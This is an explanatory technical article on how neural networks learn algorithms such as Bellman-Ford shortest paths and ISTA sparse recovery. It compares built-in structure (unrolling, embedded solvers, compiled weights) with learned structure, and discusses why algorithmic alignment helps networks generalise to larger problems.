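# Built-in versus learned algorithmic structure in neural networks, and generalisation to larger problems

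## Algorithms, neural networks and unseen problem sizes

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that turns an input into an output, and a good one works for inputs of any size. The schoolbook method for long multiplication, for example, uses the same rules for three-digit and thirty-digit numbers, though the larger numbers take more lines of working. The designer of a neural network instead chooses a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training procedure changes the weights until the formula's outputs match a set of worked examples. Trained networks often do well on new examples that resemble the training examples, but badly on larger ones. Correct behaviour on problem instances larger than any in training is called size generalisation, or length generalisation when the inputs are sequences. It is a severe case of out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation, in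 which the test inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs.

Some researchers have questioned the value of training neural networks to imitate algorithms that already work. In *Neural algorithmic reasoning*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, a researcher in the field recalls a reviewer who was "just not sure that this research should even exist". The main argument for the research is that real data often don't come in the form an algorithm needs. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Veličković and Blundell, 2021) contrasts algorithms, which give strong guarantees but are inflexible, with networks, which give few guarantees but adapt to a wide range of problems. A route-finding algorithm, for example, needs one clean number per road. Real traffic data are noisy and change by the minute, and somebody has to reduce them to those numbers before the algorithm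 can start, which loses information. A network that computed like an algorithm but worked on raw data might keep some of the reliability without that loss.

### Shortest paths on four nodes

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. For example, a graph might have four nodes, A, B, C and D, and edges A–B (length 2), B–C (length 3), A–C (length 7) and C–D (length 1). The task is to find the shortest distance from A, the source, to every other node.

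The Bellman-Ford algorithm keeps one number per node, the length of the shortest route from A found so far. It starts with 0 at A and infinity everywhere else. At each step, for every node, it adds each neighbour's number to the length of the edge between them and keeps the smallest sum, or the node's old number if that is smaller. It updates all nodes at once, using the numbers from the previous step.

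| After step | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 7 | ∞ |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

At step 1 only A has a finite value, so B gets 2 and C gets 7 by the direct edge. At step 2 the route through B lowers C to 5, while D gets 8 because its update uses C's old value of 7. D reaches its true distance, 6, at step 3, and a fourth step changes nothing. After step k, each node's value is the length of the shortest route from A that uses at most k edges.

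If a fifth node, E, is joined to D by an edge of length 2, E gets a distance of 10 at step 3 and its true distance, 8, at step 4. The larger graph needs one more step of the same rule. In a graph of n nodes, no shortest route uses more than n − 1 edges, so n − 1 steps are always enough.

The algorithmic structure, or blueprint, of this procedure is everything except the particular lengths: the procedure keeps one number per node, exchanges numbers only along edges, adds and then takes a minimum, and repeats.

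### How a graph neural network computes

A graph neural network (GNN) has a similar layout. It keeps a vector, a short list of numbers, at each node, and each of its layers updates every vector from the neighbours' vectors. Written one under the other, the Bellman-Ford step and a GNN layer look like this:

$$d_v^{(k)} = \min\Big(d_v^{(k-1)},\; \min_{u \in N(v)} \big(d_u^{(k-1)} + w_{uv}\big)\Big)$$

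$$h_v^{(k)} = U\Big(h_v^{(k-1)},\; \mathrm{AGG}_{u \in N(v)}\, M\big(h_u^{(k-1)}, w_{uv}\big)\Big)$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of node $v$, and $w_{uv}$ is the length of the edge between $u$ and $v$. The distance $d_v$ corresponds to the vector $h_v$. Adding the edge length corresponds to the message function $M$, the inner minimum to the aggregator AGG, and the comparison with the node's previous distance to the update function $U$. The designer chooses the aggregator, which may be a sum, mean, maximum or minimum, while $M$ and $U$ are small networks whose weights are learned in training. If $M$ learns to add, AGG is the minimum and $U$ learns to take the smaller of two numbers, the layer performs exactly one Bellman-Ford step.

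Two features let a GNN accept a graph of any size. Every node uses the same $M$ and $U$, so the number of weights does not grow with the graph. The aggregator also ignores the order of its inputs. It must do so because renaming or reordering the nodes does not change the graph, as Cappart, Chételat and colleagues (2021) point out in *Combinatorial Optimization and Reasoning with Graph Neural Networks*.

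A GNN can run on graphs larger than those it was trained on, but its answers may be less accurate. Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, trained GNNs to carry out Bellman-Ford on graphs of 20 nodes and tested them on graphs of 20, 50 and 100. They measured how often a network correctly identified a node's predecessor, the neighbour through which its shortest path arrives. With the mean as aggregator, final accuracy fell from 93% at 20 nodes to 44% at 100. With the maximum, it fell from 97% to 89%. Bellman-Ford takes a minimum, which a maximum can compute if the messages are negated. The loss of accuracy on larger graphs has since shrunk but not disappeared. *GraphBench* (2025) includes seven classic graph algorithms and tests networks on larger graphs than it trains them on. The standard networks did well overall but still did not extrapolate perfectly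 in size.

### Three things that change with size

"Larger" covers several changes, and a network may survive one and fail on another.

Larger problems have more elements, and often more neighbours per element. If every pair of nodes has the same chance p of an edge, a node in a graph of n nodes has about np neighbours, so doubling the number of nodes roughly doubles the number of neighbours. In networks that grow by attaching new nodes to well-connected ones, a common model of social networks, the largest neighbourhood also keeps growing. A sum over eighty neighbours is then far outside the range of the sums over ten seen in training. A minimum over eighty edges does not grow in this way, because it is still the length of one route.

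The number of steps also grows. Each layer moves information along only one edge, so a GNN with three layers cannot find the true distance to E in the five-node graph, however well it has learnt each step. The usual remedy is to apply one layer repeatedly, with the same weights, for as many steps as the graph needs. This is risky because the network then runs for far more steps than it did in training.

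The range of values also shifts, because longer routes have larger totals. The number that stands in for infinity changes too. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, use a number greater than the sum of all edge lengths, so it must be more than 13 in the four-node graph, and this minimum rises with every added edge. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied plain feedforward networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. They found that outside the range of the training data, the output of these networks quickly becomes a straight line along any line away from the origin. A network that fits the curve x² between −1 and 1 is therefore badly wrong at 10. It can be right at 10 if the target is a straight line, as addition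 is. That fact explains much of the interest in algorithmic alignment, the match between a network's parts and an algorithm's sub-steps.

These changes can happen separately. Multiplying every edge length by 100 changes the values but not the graph's structure. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, measured the depth of the random graphs in one common benchmark, meaning the number of edges from the source to the farthest node. The average depth rose only from 2.6 at 16 nodes to 4.1 at 800, so a network can pass that test at fifty times its training size without running for many steps. Their mazes, by contrast, have about two neighbours per node and depths of up to 403.

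### Why fitting small instances does not settle the large ones

Suppose no shortest path in the training graphs has more than two edges. A network that computes the best route with at most two edges then makes no errors in training. On the four-node graph, however, it gives 8 for D instead of the correct answer, 6. More training data of the same kind would not expose the mistake, because the two-edge rule and the true rule agree on all of it. A rule that is correct on the training distribution but is not the intended computation is called a shortcut.

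Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2020) proved a general version in *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*. For example, one GNN can count the edges of a graph of any size by finding each node's number of neighbours in its first layer, summing these numbers and halving the total. But another GNN gives the correct count when every node has a number of neighbours that occurred in training, and a wrong count otherwise. Their theorem covers any task that requires predicting a number for a whole graph and that a GNN can solve. If each large graph contains a local pattern absent from the small ones, then some GNN, at most three layers deeper than the one that solves the task, is perfect on the small graphs and wrong by an arbitrarily large amount on the large ones.

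Training may not find a bad solution even if one exists, and the evidence on whether it does is less clear-cut. The same group show that when a one-layer GNN is trained to count edges on a training set with too little variety, training has probability 1, over the random starting weights, of reaching a solution that fails on other sizes. In their experiments on synthetic graphs, GNNs also tended to learn bad solutions when the large graphs had unfamiliar local patterns, even when a good one existed. By contrast, Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, give conditions under which low error on a finite set of small, carefully chosen instances, together with a limit on how sharply the network's output can change, guarantees a small error at every size. They also identify tasks that standard GNNs cannot learn at all.

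Ordinary statistical learning theory is little help here, because it assumes that training and test inputs come from the same distribution, and graphs of 20 nodes and graphs of 1,000 do not overlap. Something other than the data has to favour the intended rule. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. The network's architecture is one source of it, and *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) lists many others, including data augmentation, the order of the training examples and the optimisation method. Every network therefore has some inductive bias, whether or not anyone chose it. A bias towards simplicity is not enough by itself. In the edge-counting case, the solution that works at all sizes is in general not the one with the smallest weights, so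 the standard penalties on large weights do not lead to it.

### The range of designs

How much of an algorithm's structure to fix in advance is a matter of degree. Shlezinger, Eldar and Boyd (2022), in *Model-Based Deep Learning*, describe a continuous range for decision-making methods, with hand-built solvers that have few parameters at one end and generic networks that have very many at the other. Extended to learned programs, and with shortest paths as the example, it looks like this:

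| Design | Fixed by the designer | Found by training | Shortest paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed algorithm inside a network | The whole procedure | The procedure's inputs | A network estimates travel times from traffic data and Bellman-Ford does the rest |
| Unrolled algorithm | The form and number of the iterations | Some constants or matrices in each iteration | Three layers, each a Bellman-Ford step with trainable factors |
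| Architecture shaped like the algorithm | Which elements interact, the aggregator, the repetition | The functions $M$ and $U$ | A GNN with a minimum aggregator, repeated as needed |
| General network | Little that is specific to the task | The whole procedure, held in the weights | A network reads the edges as a list and outputs distances |
| Learned program | A memory or a language with basic operations | The sequence of operations | Code with a loop over the edges |

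Adjacent rows differ only slightly. Shlezinger and colleagues start with an iterative solver whose two constants engineers normally set by hand. Training can instead choose one pair of values to use at every iteration. Unrolling turns each iteration into a network layer, which allows a separate pair for each iteration. A more flexible version also trains the matrices inside the update. Each change makes the solver more flexible but somewhat less predictable.

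More general networks can be much less accurate when training data are limited. Veličković and colleagues also trained an LSTM, a general-purpose network for sequences, on the same 20-node shortest-path task, with each graph written out as a list of edges. It predicted the right predecessor 47% of the time at 20 nodes and 27% at 100. This result comes from one small network trained on a few hundred graphs, so it does not show that general networks must fail. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues for what he calls soft inductive biases, which keep the model flexible and favour simpler solutions that fit the data without ruling out others. Learned programs are hard to place in this range because the designer fixes very little about the solution, yet if the search finds the right loop, the result is an ordinary algorithm that runs on graphs of any size.

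A designer can put knowledge into other parts of the learning process besides the architecture. In *Informed Machine Learning*, von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019) sort the options by the part they affect: the training data, the set of functions the model can express, the training objective or the finished model's output. For Bellman-Ford, choosing a minimum aggregator puts knowledge in the architecture. A designer can also put knowledge in the supervision by using the rows of the distance table as training targets, one per step, in addition to the final answer. These intermediate targets are called hints.

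Input features can also build in knowledge of a problem. Xu and colleagues trained GNNs to predict the motion of bodies under gravity, where the force depends nonlinearly on distance. When they computed the nonlinear term beforehand and supplied it as a feature, the networks handled unseen masses and distances better, although the feature contained no new information. They also found that, for shortest paths, errors on unfamiliar graphs were lowest when the training graphs were neither very sparse nor very dense.

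Checking the output requires no change to the network. In a correct set of distances, each node's distance, except the source's, equals the smallest sum of a neighbour's distance and the length of the edge from that neighbour. The two-edge shortcut fails this check because it gives D a distance of 8, while C's distance of 5 plus the edge of length 1 from C to D gives 6. The check detects the error but doesn't provide a method for finding the right answer.

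## Networks with a fixed algorithm inside

The most rigid designs keep an algorithm's steps and let training adjust only the numbers used in them. Unrolling is the easiest of these designs to follow in detail.

### Unrolling a solver for sparse signals

Suppose an instrument records N numbers, x, and an engineer wants to recover the longer list of M numbers, z, that produced them. The two obey x = Dz plus noise, where D is a known matrix called the dictionary. With more unknowns than measurements, many different z fit the data equally well. In sparse recovery, the engineer assumes that most entries of z are zero and looks for the z that minimises

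$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - Dz\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term measures how badly z fits the measurements. The second is a constant λ times the sum of the absolute values of z's entries, and it favours solutions with many zeros.

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) finds the minimum by repeating one step:

$$z^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{ST}\Big(z^{(t)} + \tfrac{1}{L} D^\top (x - Dz^{(t)}),\; \tfrac{\lambda}{L}\Big)$$

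The first expression in the bracket moves z slightly towards a better fit, with the step size controlled by the constant L. Soft thresholding (ST) then moves every entry towards zero by λ/L, setting any entry with magnitude below λ/L to exactly zero.

For example, let x be (3, 4) and let the columns of D be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Both (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5) reproduce x exactly, and the second is sparser. With λ = 1 and L = 2, ISTA goes from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1.5, 2), then (0.9, 1.45, 2.1), then about (0.82, 1.39, 2.2). The minimum is at (0, 0, 4), because the penalty shrinks the 5. ISTA moves towards it slowly, and after the first iteration the third entry grows by only 0.1 per iteration.

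Multiplying out the bracket gives

$$z^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{ST}\big(W_z z^{(t)} + W_x x,\; \theta\big), \qquad W_z = I - \tfrac{1}{L}D^\top D,\quad W_x = \tfrac{1}{L}D^\top,\quad \theta = \tfrac{\lambda}{L}$$

This is two matrix multiplications followed by a simple nonlinear function, the same form as a network layer. In 2010 Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun proposed treating it as one. Their network, Learned ISTA (LISTA), stacks a fixed number of these layers, with trainable matrices and thresholds. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *A Design Space Study for LISTA and Beyond*, start training from the values above, which make the network identical to ISTA, and then adjust them until the last layer's output matches known signals.

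In the example, raising the first layer's threshold from 0.5 to 2 would remove both wrong entries at once, but it would also erase a weaker signal such as (0, 0, 3) in that layer. A trained LISTA needs few layers because it specialises in signals like those it trained on.

LISTA also gives up some of ISTA's generality. ISTA accepts any dictionary, whereas LISTA's trained matrices have fixed dimensions and fit only one, so a network for 500 unknowns cannot take 600. Training only a step size and a threshold for each layer avoids some of this loss, because the network can then compute its matrices from whatever dictionary it receives. According to theoretical work that Meng and colleagues summarise, training only these parameters is enough for the error to shrink by a constant factor per layer, which is faster than ISTA's usual rate.

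### How much data the structure saves

Unrolling uses knowledge of how the measurements arise from the signal, which a generic network would have to learn. Atchadé, Liu and Zhu (2025), in *A statistical perspective on algorithm unrolling models for inverse problems*, worked out how many fewer training examples are needed with this knowledge. In the network they studied, every layer uses the known measurement process to take one step towards a better fit, then applies a small trained network in place of soft thresholding. The small network has the same weights in every layer.

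When there are at least as many measurements (N) as unknowns (M), unlike in the sparse example, the error of the unrolled network falls with the number of training examples n at least as fast as $n^{-1/(2+M)}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. A method that ignores the measurement process and assumes only that the answer varies smoothly with the measurements can guarantee no better than $n^{-1/(2+N)}$. At these rates, with 2 unknowns and 8 measurements, halving the error takes 16 times as much data for the unrolled network and 1,024 times as much for the other method. If a small network can represent the step that replaces soft thresholding, the unrolled network's rate improves to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and four times as much data is enough to halve the error.

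The same bound gets worse with more layers. Adding layers to an unrolled network can make it less accurate on new data, even though more iterations bring ISTA closer to its answer. Atchadé and colleagues have not proved that this must happen, but they saw it in all their numerical experiments. They recommend choosing the depth to suit the size of the training set. Their theorems, like ordinary statistical learning theory, assume a single distribution, so the saving in data may not carry over to larger or different problems.

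### Whether a search can find a better network

The algorithm determines how an unrolled network's layers are connected, and those connections might not be the best for training. Meng and colleagues tested this on a 16-layer LISTA with 250 measurements and 500 unknowns. They let an automatic search add connections from any layer to any later one and replace soft thresholding with a ReLU or a variant of it, which allows about 10³⁹ networks. Each search trained more than 25,000 of them. They then combined the connections that most of the best 50 networks shared into a single network with 42 extra connections. They searched only on noise-free data and retrained the resulting network for each of the other settings.

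The table gives the errors in decibels, where a value 10 lower means an error ten times smaller. The second column shows results for a network unrolled from FISTA, a faster relative of ISTA. The third is for a LISTA in which every layer also receives the output of all earlier layers.

| Setting | LISTA | Unrolled FISTA | Fully connected LISTA | Searched network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | −43.3 | −47.3 | −48.3 | −54.2 |
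| Trained without noise, tested with strong noise | −7.6 | −13.0 | −13.3 | −13.3 |
| Trained without noise, tested with isolated corrupted values | −6.0 | −9.2 | −11.3 | −11.7 |
| Tested with a slightly altered dictionary | −28.9 | −29.8 | −30.4 | −30.4 |
| One tenth of the training data | −32.4 | −42.6 | −38.4 | −49.6 |
| One twentieth of the training data | −26.0 | −35.3 | −26.9 | −35.4 |

Without noise, the searched network's error is about one-twelfth of LISTA's. Most of that lead disappears under distribution shift. Altering the dictionary multiplies LISTA's error by about 27 and the searched network's by about 240, leaving them only 1.5 decibels apart. With very little training data, the network derived by hand from FISTA does as well as the searched one, while the fully connected version is hardly better than plain LISTA.

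The search could replace soft thresholding, the algorithm's nonlinear step, in every layer, but all of the best 50 networks kept it in all 16 and changed only the connections around it. Meng and colleagues conclude that unrolling "is a good answer, but usually not the best". However, all their candidates are close relatives of LISTA, so the study doesn't measure how much better unrolling is than a generic network.

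### A complete solver as one layer

A designer can also place a whole solver inside a network, so that the network only has to learn to produce the solver's inputs. A common test uses maps from the video game Warcraft II. Each image shows 12 × 12 tiles of terrain, and each tile has a crossing cost. The training data contain the image and the cheapest path across it, but not the costs. An image network predicts one cost per tile, and a shortest-path solver computes the path from those costs. *Learning with Algorithmic Supervision via Continuous Relaxations* (2021) used a modified Bellman-Ford algorithm as the solver and found exactly the right path on 88.4% of maps. It also reports that earlier networks with a built-in solver clearly beat an image network that had to predict the path without one. Later versions of the same solver in *Newton Losses* (2024) found the right path on 94% to 96%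 of maps.

These networks are difficult to train because gradient descent relies on small changes in the costs changing the result, and with a solver they may not. In the earlier four-node graph, the route from A to C is 5 long through B and 7 long directly. If the network wrongly predicts 4 for the direct edge, the solver returns the direct route. Raising the prediction to 4.1 doesn't change the route, because the direct one is still shorter. The derivative is therefore zero, and training gets no signal.

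The method in *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers* runs the solver a second time on altered costs. It works as follows in the example:

1. The solver returns the direct route, and the training data show that the route through B is correct.
2. The method adds a constant δ to the length of the edge that the solver should not have used, and subtracts δ from the two edges that it should have used. With δ = 1, A–B becomes 1, B–C becomes 2 and A–C becomes 5.
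3. The solver runs again and now returns the route through B, with a length of 3.
4. The difference between the two routes, divided by δ, serves as the gradient. The next training step makes the network predict shorter lengths for A–B and B–C and a longer one for A–C.

With δ = 0.2, the solver would still choose the direct route, at 4.2 against 4.6, and the gradient would again be zero. A larger δ gives a nonzero gradient more often, but the gradient is a cruder approximation. Because the method uses only the solver's outputs, existing solvers work unchanged. The same paper applies it to Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, the commercial optimiser Gurobi and a solver that pairs up the nodes of a graph with the lowest total edge weight.

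Another method is to smooth the algorithm itself, for example by replacing each minimum with a weighted average that strongly favours the smallest value. The smoothed algorithm has useful derivatives but gives slightly wrong answers. *AAC* (2026), a paper on faster route searches, bounds the error of a smoothed Bellman-Ford by a sum of small terms along the path. The bound shrinks as the smoothing gets weaker, but at any fixed smoothing it grows with path length, so *AAC* uses the smoothed distances only in training.

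An exact solver's accuracy does not depend on path length, and after training only its inputs can be wrong. Vlastelica, Rolinek and Martius (2021), in *Neuro-algorithmic Policies Enable Fast Combinatorial Generalization*, used such a solver to control agents in changing environments. Their network predicts how the cost of each position will change over time, and the solver plans the lowest-cost route. With little training data, the agents handled new situations considerably better than agents trained by standard methods. The method requires a control problem that reduces to finding a shortest path. In particular, Vlastelica and colleagues assume that the description of the world splits into separate parts.

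Value iteration, a standard planning algorithm for actions with uncertain results, can also run inside a network. For each state, it stores the best total reward available from there. At every step it replaces that value with the reward of the best action plus the average value of the states that action may lead to. In 2016 Aviv Tamar and colleagues introduced Value Iteration Networks, which carry out these steps with ordinary image-processing layers. On a grid, the average for each action is a weighted sum over neighbouring cells, with the same weights everywhere, and the network picks the best action by taking a maximum. It learns the rewards and the weights from examples of good behaviour. As with Bellman-Ford, a larger map needs more iterations of the same step.

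### The scalar bottleneck

A solver's guarantees hold only for inputs that meet its preconditions. Dijkstra's algorithm, for example, needs edge lengths that are not negative, so a network that feeds it must never predict a negative one. It is harder to ensure that the inputs describe the real problem correctly, which was the difficulty with the traffic data. Veličković and Blundell give the older example of a 1955 study of railway bottlenecks, in which T. E. Harris and F. S. Ross admitted that estimating the capacity of railway tracks was "to a considerable extent, an art".

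The solver treats each number as exact. If a network predicts 4.9 for the edge A–C instead of 7, the solver chooses the direct route, although the route through B has a length of only 5. A prediction of 5.1 is almost as wrong but does no harm. Veličković and Blundell argue that this reliance on single numbers, the scalar bottleneck, hurts most when there are too few data to estimate the numbers well. Their remedy is a neural executor, a network trained to carry out the algorithm's steps on long vectors instead of single numbers. They then freeze the executor's weights and train new input and output layers for the real task. As evidence they cite XLVIN, a planning system with an executor for value iteration. When data were scarce, it did better than a system that ran value iteration directly on predicted numbers.

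Ong (2023), in *Probing the foundations of neural algorithmic reasoning*, rebuilt XLVIN and, after changing the training procedure, reproduced its advantage over simpler systems on classic control tasks. However, removing the executor made no substantial difference to performance, so the advantage probably came from something else. The results were also very noisy, so these tasks are a poor test of the argument.

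Ong then turned to Warcraft maps, where the right algorithm is clear. For every tile, the network had to predict the previous tile on the lowest-weight path from the top-left corner to that tile. All versions used the same image network and differed in the module that followed it. Ong trained them on 12 × 12 maps and tested them on 12 × 12 and 18 × 18 maps.

| Module after the image network | Accuracy | Seconds per pass through the training data |
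|---|---|---|
| One Bellman-Ford solver, with one number per edge | Better than an image network alone | 9.2 |
| Frozen neural executor | No substantial gain over one solver | 42.5 |
| GNN with random starting weights, trained on the maps | Better than one solver or a frozen executor | 51.4 |
| Many Bellman-Ford solvers in parallel, each with its own edge lengths | About level with the best on small maps, clearly best on larger ones | 11.4 |

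A single solver did worse than a trainable GNN, so the bottleneck was real, but the frozen executor did not remove it. Unfreezing the executor helped, but it then did no better than a GNN that had not been trained on the algorithm. Running many copies of the exact algorithm in parallel worked best and took little extra time. Ong attributes the single solver's weaker results to running only one instance of the algorithm. In a harder version of the task, with fixed rules for breaking ties, some of the copies received edge lengths that rose steadily across the map. Ong suggests that the network used these lengths to track position, which the solvers could not otherwise represent.

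Ong, Huszár and Veličković reached the same conclusion in 2024 in *Parallelising Differentiable Algorithms Removes the Scalar Bottleneck*, although one of them had helped propose the frozen executor. Their evidence covers only Bellman-Ford on one artificial task that fits it closely, and an executor could still work better on problems that match no known algorithm. In the parallel solvers, each copy computes exact distances for the lengths it gets, but trained layers choose those lengths and turn the distances into an answer, and nothing guarantees that these layers are right.

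### Networks that advise an exact algorithm

For some problems, such as finding the maximum independent set (the largest set of nodes in a graph with no edge between any two of them), no fast exact algorithm is known. A network can still make a few of the decisions and leave the rest to an exact method. Li, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Neural Tractability via Structure*, use the fact that such problems become tractable on graphs that are close to being trees, as measured by treewidth. The work of an exact solver based on treewidth grows exponentially with the treewidth but only linearly with the graph's size.

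Li and colleagues take a complete solution from any neural solver and keep only its decisions at a small set of nodes, chosen so that the rest of the graph has low treewidth. The exact solver then finds the best completion. The result is never worse than the network's own solution, and it is optimal if the kept decisions agree with some optimal solution. Both guarantees hold for graphs of any size and for any network.

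The measured gains are small. On one set of sparse graphs, exact completion raised the average size of the sets from 286.46 to 286.55 nodes, so the network had already filled in most of the remainder well and the errors lay in the decisions it kept. Changing some of those decisions at random over several rounds helped more, raising the best of 20 attempts from 290.55 to 293.90. A specialised solver, KaMIS, reached 299.97 with a ten-minute limit. The treewidth method also improved networks trained on small sparse graphs and run on larger ones. On large dense graphs it added an average of only 0.01 nodes.

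### Writing the algorithm into the weights

If a network's architecture can express an algorithm, a designer can calculate the weights instead of training them, which is called neural compilation. *Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) compiles Bellman-Ford into a small GNN with about 500 weights. Each node holds four numbers: its distance from the source, whether the search has reached it, its predecessor and its own label. The aggregator is a weighted average. The compiled weights multiply each candidate distance by a large negative number before the network turns the results into averaging weights, so almost all the weight falls on the smallest distance and the average approximates the minimum.

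Compiled networks can still have a size limit, depending on how the designer writes the algorithm. To make inactive nodes keep their values, Saldyt and Kambhampati added a matrix with one row and one column for every node. This made compilation easier, but the network worked only for graphs of one size. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, wrote arithmetic circuits into two existing language models without any training. On six-digit problems the models got 99% and 100% right, against 42% and 62% after ordinary fine-tuning on 12,800 examples. Each circuit handles a fixed number of digits, between four and eight, whereas the schoolbook method works for any number of digits.

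Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) show in *Spec2Weights* how exactly a designer can know such limits. They had a language model write the weights of small networks from plain-language descriptions, then proved on which inputs the networks are correct. Their shortest-path network has only 11 nonzero weights. Each node stores a closeness instead of a distance, starting at 4,096 for the source and 0 for all other nodes. At every step, each node subtracts the edge length from each neighbour's closeness and keeps the largest result. Subtracting the final closeness from 4,096 gives the distance.

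The proof covers graphs of every size if the edge lengths are whole numbers from 1 to 5 and the network runs for at least n − 1 steps on a graph of n nodes. Under those conditions, the network's answer is correct exactly when the true distance is at most 4,096. Bhattacharjee and colleagues correctly predicted that on a long chain of edges of length 5, the first error would occur at the 820th edge. The network had passed every test on graphs of up to 200 nodes, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the limit. For longer distances, the network outputs 4,096 with no sign of an error. With 16-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic, the answers are wrong from the first edge.

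Gradient descent often fails to find these solutions even when the architecture allows them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also wrote a network that finds distances in mazes of any size, then trained a version of the same architecture, four times as wide, on small mazes. The trained network was almost perfect on 10 × 10 mazes but got at most 0.15% of cells right on 30 × 30 mazes. Saldyt and Kambhampati trained 1,024 tiny networks that were large enough to run Bellman-Ford exactly. Their average accuracy was 74%, and the best reached 89%. When Saldyt and Kambhampati started from their two exact compiled networks and trained them further on correct examples, average accuracy fell from 100% to 81% and 82%, and results varied widely with the order of the training data.

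## Why a network shaped like the algorithm learns and extrapolates better

A GNN with a minimum aggregator can run Bellman-Ford, but so can many other networks. The simplest is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, with no built-in structure for nodes or edges. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) proved in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* that for any GNN there is an MLP that can represent everything the GNN can, provided the number of objects in the input has an upper limit. MLPs still do far worse than GNNs on many tasks. Both can represent the right answer, so the difference must come from what they learn from a limited number of examples.

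### How alignment reduces the data a network needs

Xu and colleagues measure how hard a function g is to learn by its sample complexity. Suppose the inputs x come from a distribution D, and a training method turns M examples into a function f. The method has learned g well enough if

$$\mathbb{P}_{x\sim D}\big[\lVert f(x)-g(x)\rVert\le\varepsilon\big]\;\ge\;1-\delta$$

Here ε is the largest acceptable error, and δ is the largest share of new inputs on which the error may exceed ε. The sample complexity C(g, ε, δ) is the smallest M that meets both limits.

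Now take a network with n modules, such as the small MLPs inside a GNN. The network (M, ε, δ)-algorithmically aligns with g if it meets two conditions:

1. There are functions f₁, …, fₙ, one per module, such that the network computes g when these functions take the modules' places.
2. Each module has a training method for which $n\cdot\max_i C(f_i,\varepsilon,\delta)\le M$.

A small M means good alignment, and M depends heavily on the hardest module. If three modules need 1,000 examples each and a fourth needs 50,000, M is 4 × 50,000 = 200,000. A module that the network applies to every pair of nodes counts only once, because it uses the same weights for every pair.

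The main theorem is that a network which aligns with g in this sense learns g from M examples, with an error of order ε and a failure rate of order δ. It holds under three assumptions:

1. Training is stable: if a module's training inputs shift slightly, the function it learns shifts by at most a constant L₀ times the largest of those shifts.
2. The modules train one after another. Each receives the outputs of the earlier modules as inputs and the correct intermediate results as targets.
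3. A change in the input of a trained module changes its output by at most a constant L₁ times as much.

The second assumption is the most restrictive. Training usually adjusts all modules at once and uses only the final answers, whereas under this assumption every module gets the equivalent of a hint. Xu and colleagues study the usual case only in experiments.

The constant hidden in "of order ε" also depends on depth. In the proof, the error after each module is at most L₀ + L₁ times the error before it, plus ε. If L₀ + L₁ is 2, the bound is 7ε after three modules and about a million times ε after twenty. The theorem treats problem size as a constant, so it gives no guarantee for larger problems that need more steps.

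### One step against a whole loop

An MLP needs more data because it has to learn the algorithm's loops as well as its steps. Xu and colleagues make this precise with a second theorem, which extends earlier work on very wide two-layer MLPs. The theorem covers functions that are sums of terms α(β·x)ᵖ, where p is 1 or an even number. The number of examples sufficient to learn such a function grows with the sum of p|α|‖β‖ᵖ over its terms.

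Suppose the task is to add up the squared differences between all pairs of 25 numbers. One squared difference, (x − y)², has β = (1, −1) and p = 2, so it contributes 2 × 2 = 4 to the bound. A GNN applies the same module to every pair, so it has to learn this function only once, and its bound is 4. An MLP has separate weights for each position, so what it learns about the 1st and 2nd numbers does not carry over to the 3rd and 9th. It has to learn the function 600 times, once for each ordered pair, which gives a bound of 2,400. In general, the MLP's bound is larger by a factor that grows with the square of the number of objects. Both figures are upper bounds, so they don't prove that an MLP needs that many examples.

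Similarly, for shortest paths, the modules of a GNN have to learn one Bellman-Ford update, and the architecture supplies the loops over neighbours, nodes and steps. An MLP has to encode those loops in its weights.

### Four tests of the theory

Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on tasks of increasing complexity, using MLPs, GNNs and Deep Sets. Deep Sets applies one MLP to each object separately, adds up the results and passes the sum to a second MLP. The researchers tuned every model until it fitted its training set perfectly, so the test accuracy reflects only how well it generalised.

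| Task | Training examples | Best-aligned design | Accuracy | Worse-aligned designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest difference in value among 25 treasures | 50,000 | Deep Sets | 96% | MLP: 9% |
| Colours of the two treasures farthest apart | 60,000 | GNN | Over 90% | Deep Sets: 21% |
| Cheapest route to a chosen monster in a game | 200,000 | GNN with 4 or 7 layers | 94% or 95% | GNNs with fewer layers, Deep Sets and MLPs generalised poorly |
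| Whether some of six numbers add up to zero | 40,000 | Neural Exhaustive Search | 98% | All others: much worse |

Sorting the treasures by value before feeding them to the MLP raised its accuracy on the first task from 9% to 100%. The answer is then the last value minus the first, so the MLP no longer has to learn a loop.

Deep Sets failed on the second task because it never processes two objects together. A sum f(x) + f(y) cannot show whether two objects are the same by being zero exactly when x = y, because setting x = y gives f(x) = 0 for every x, which makes the sum zero for every pair. The second MLP therefore has to reconstruct all the comparisons from a single total, which takes many examples.

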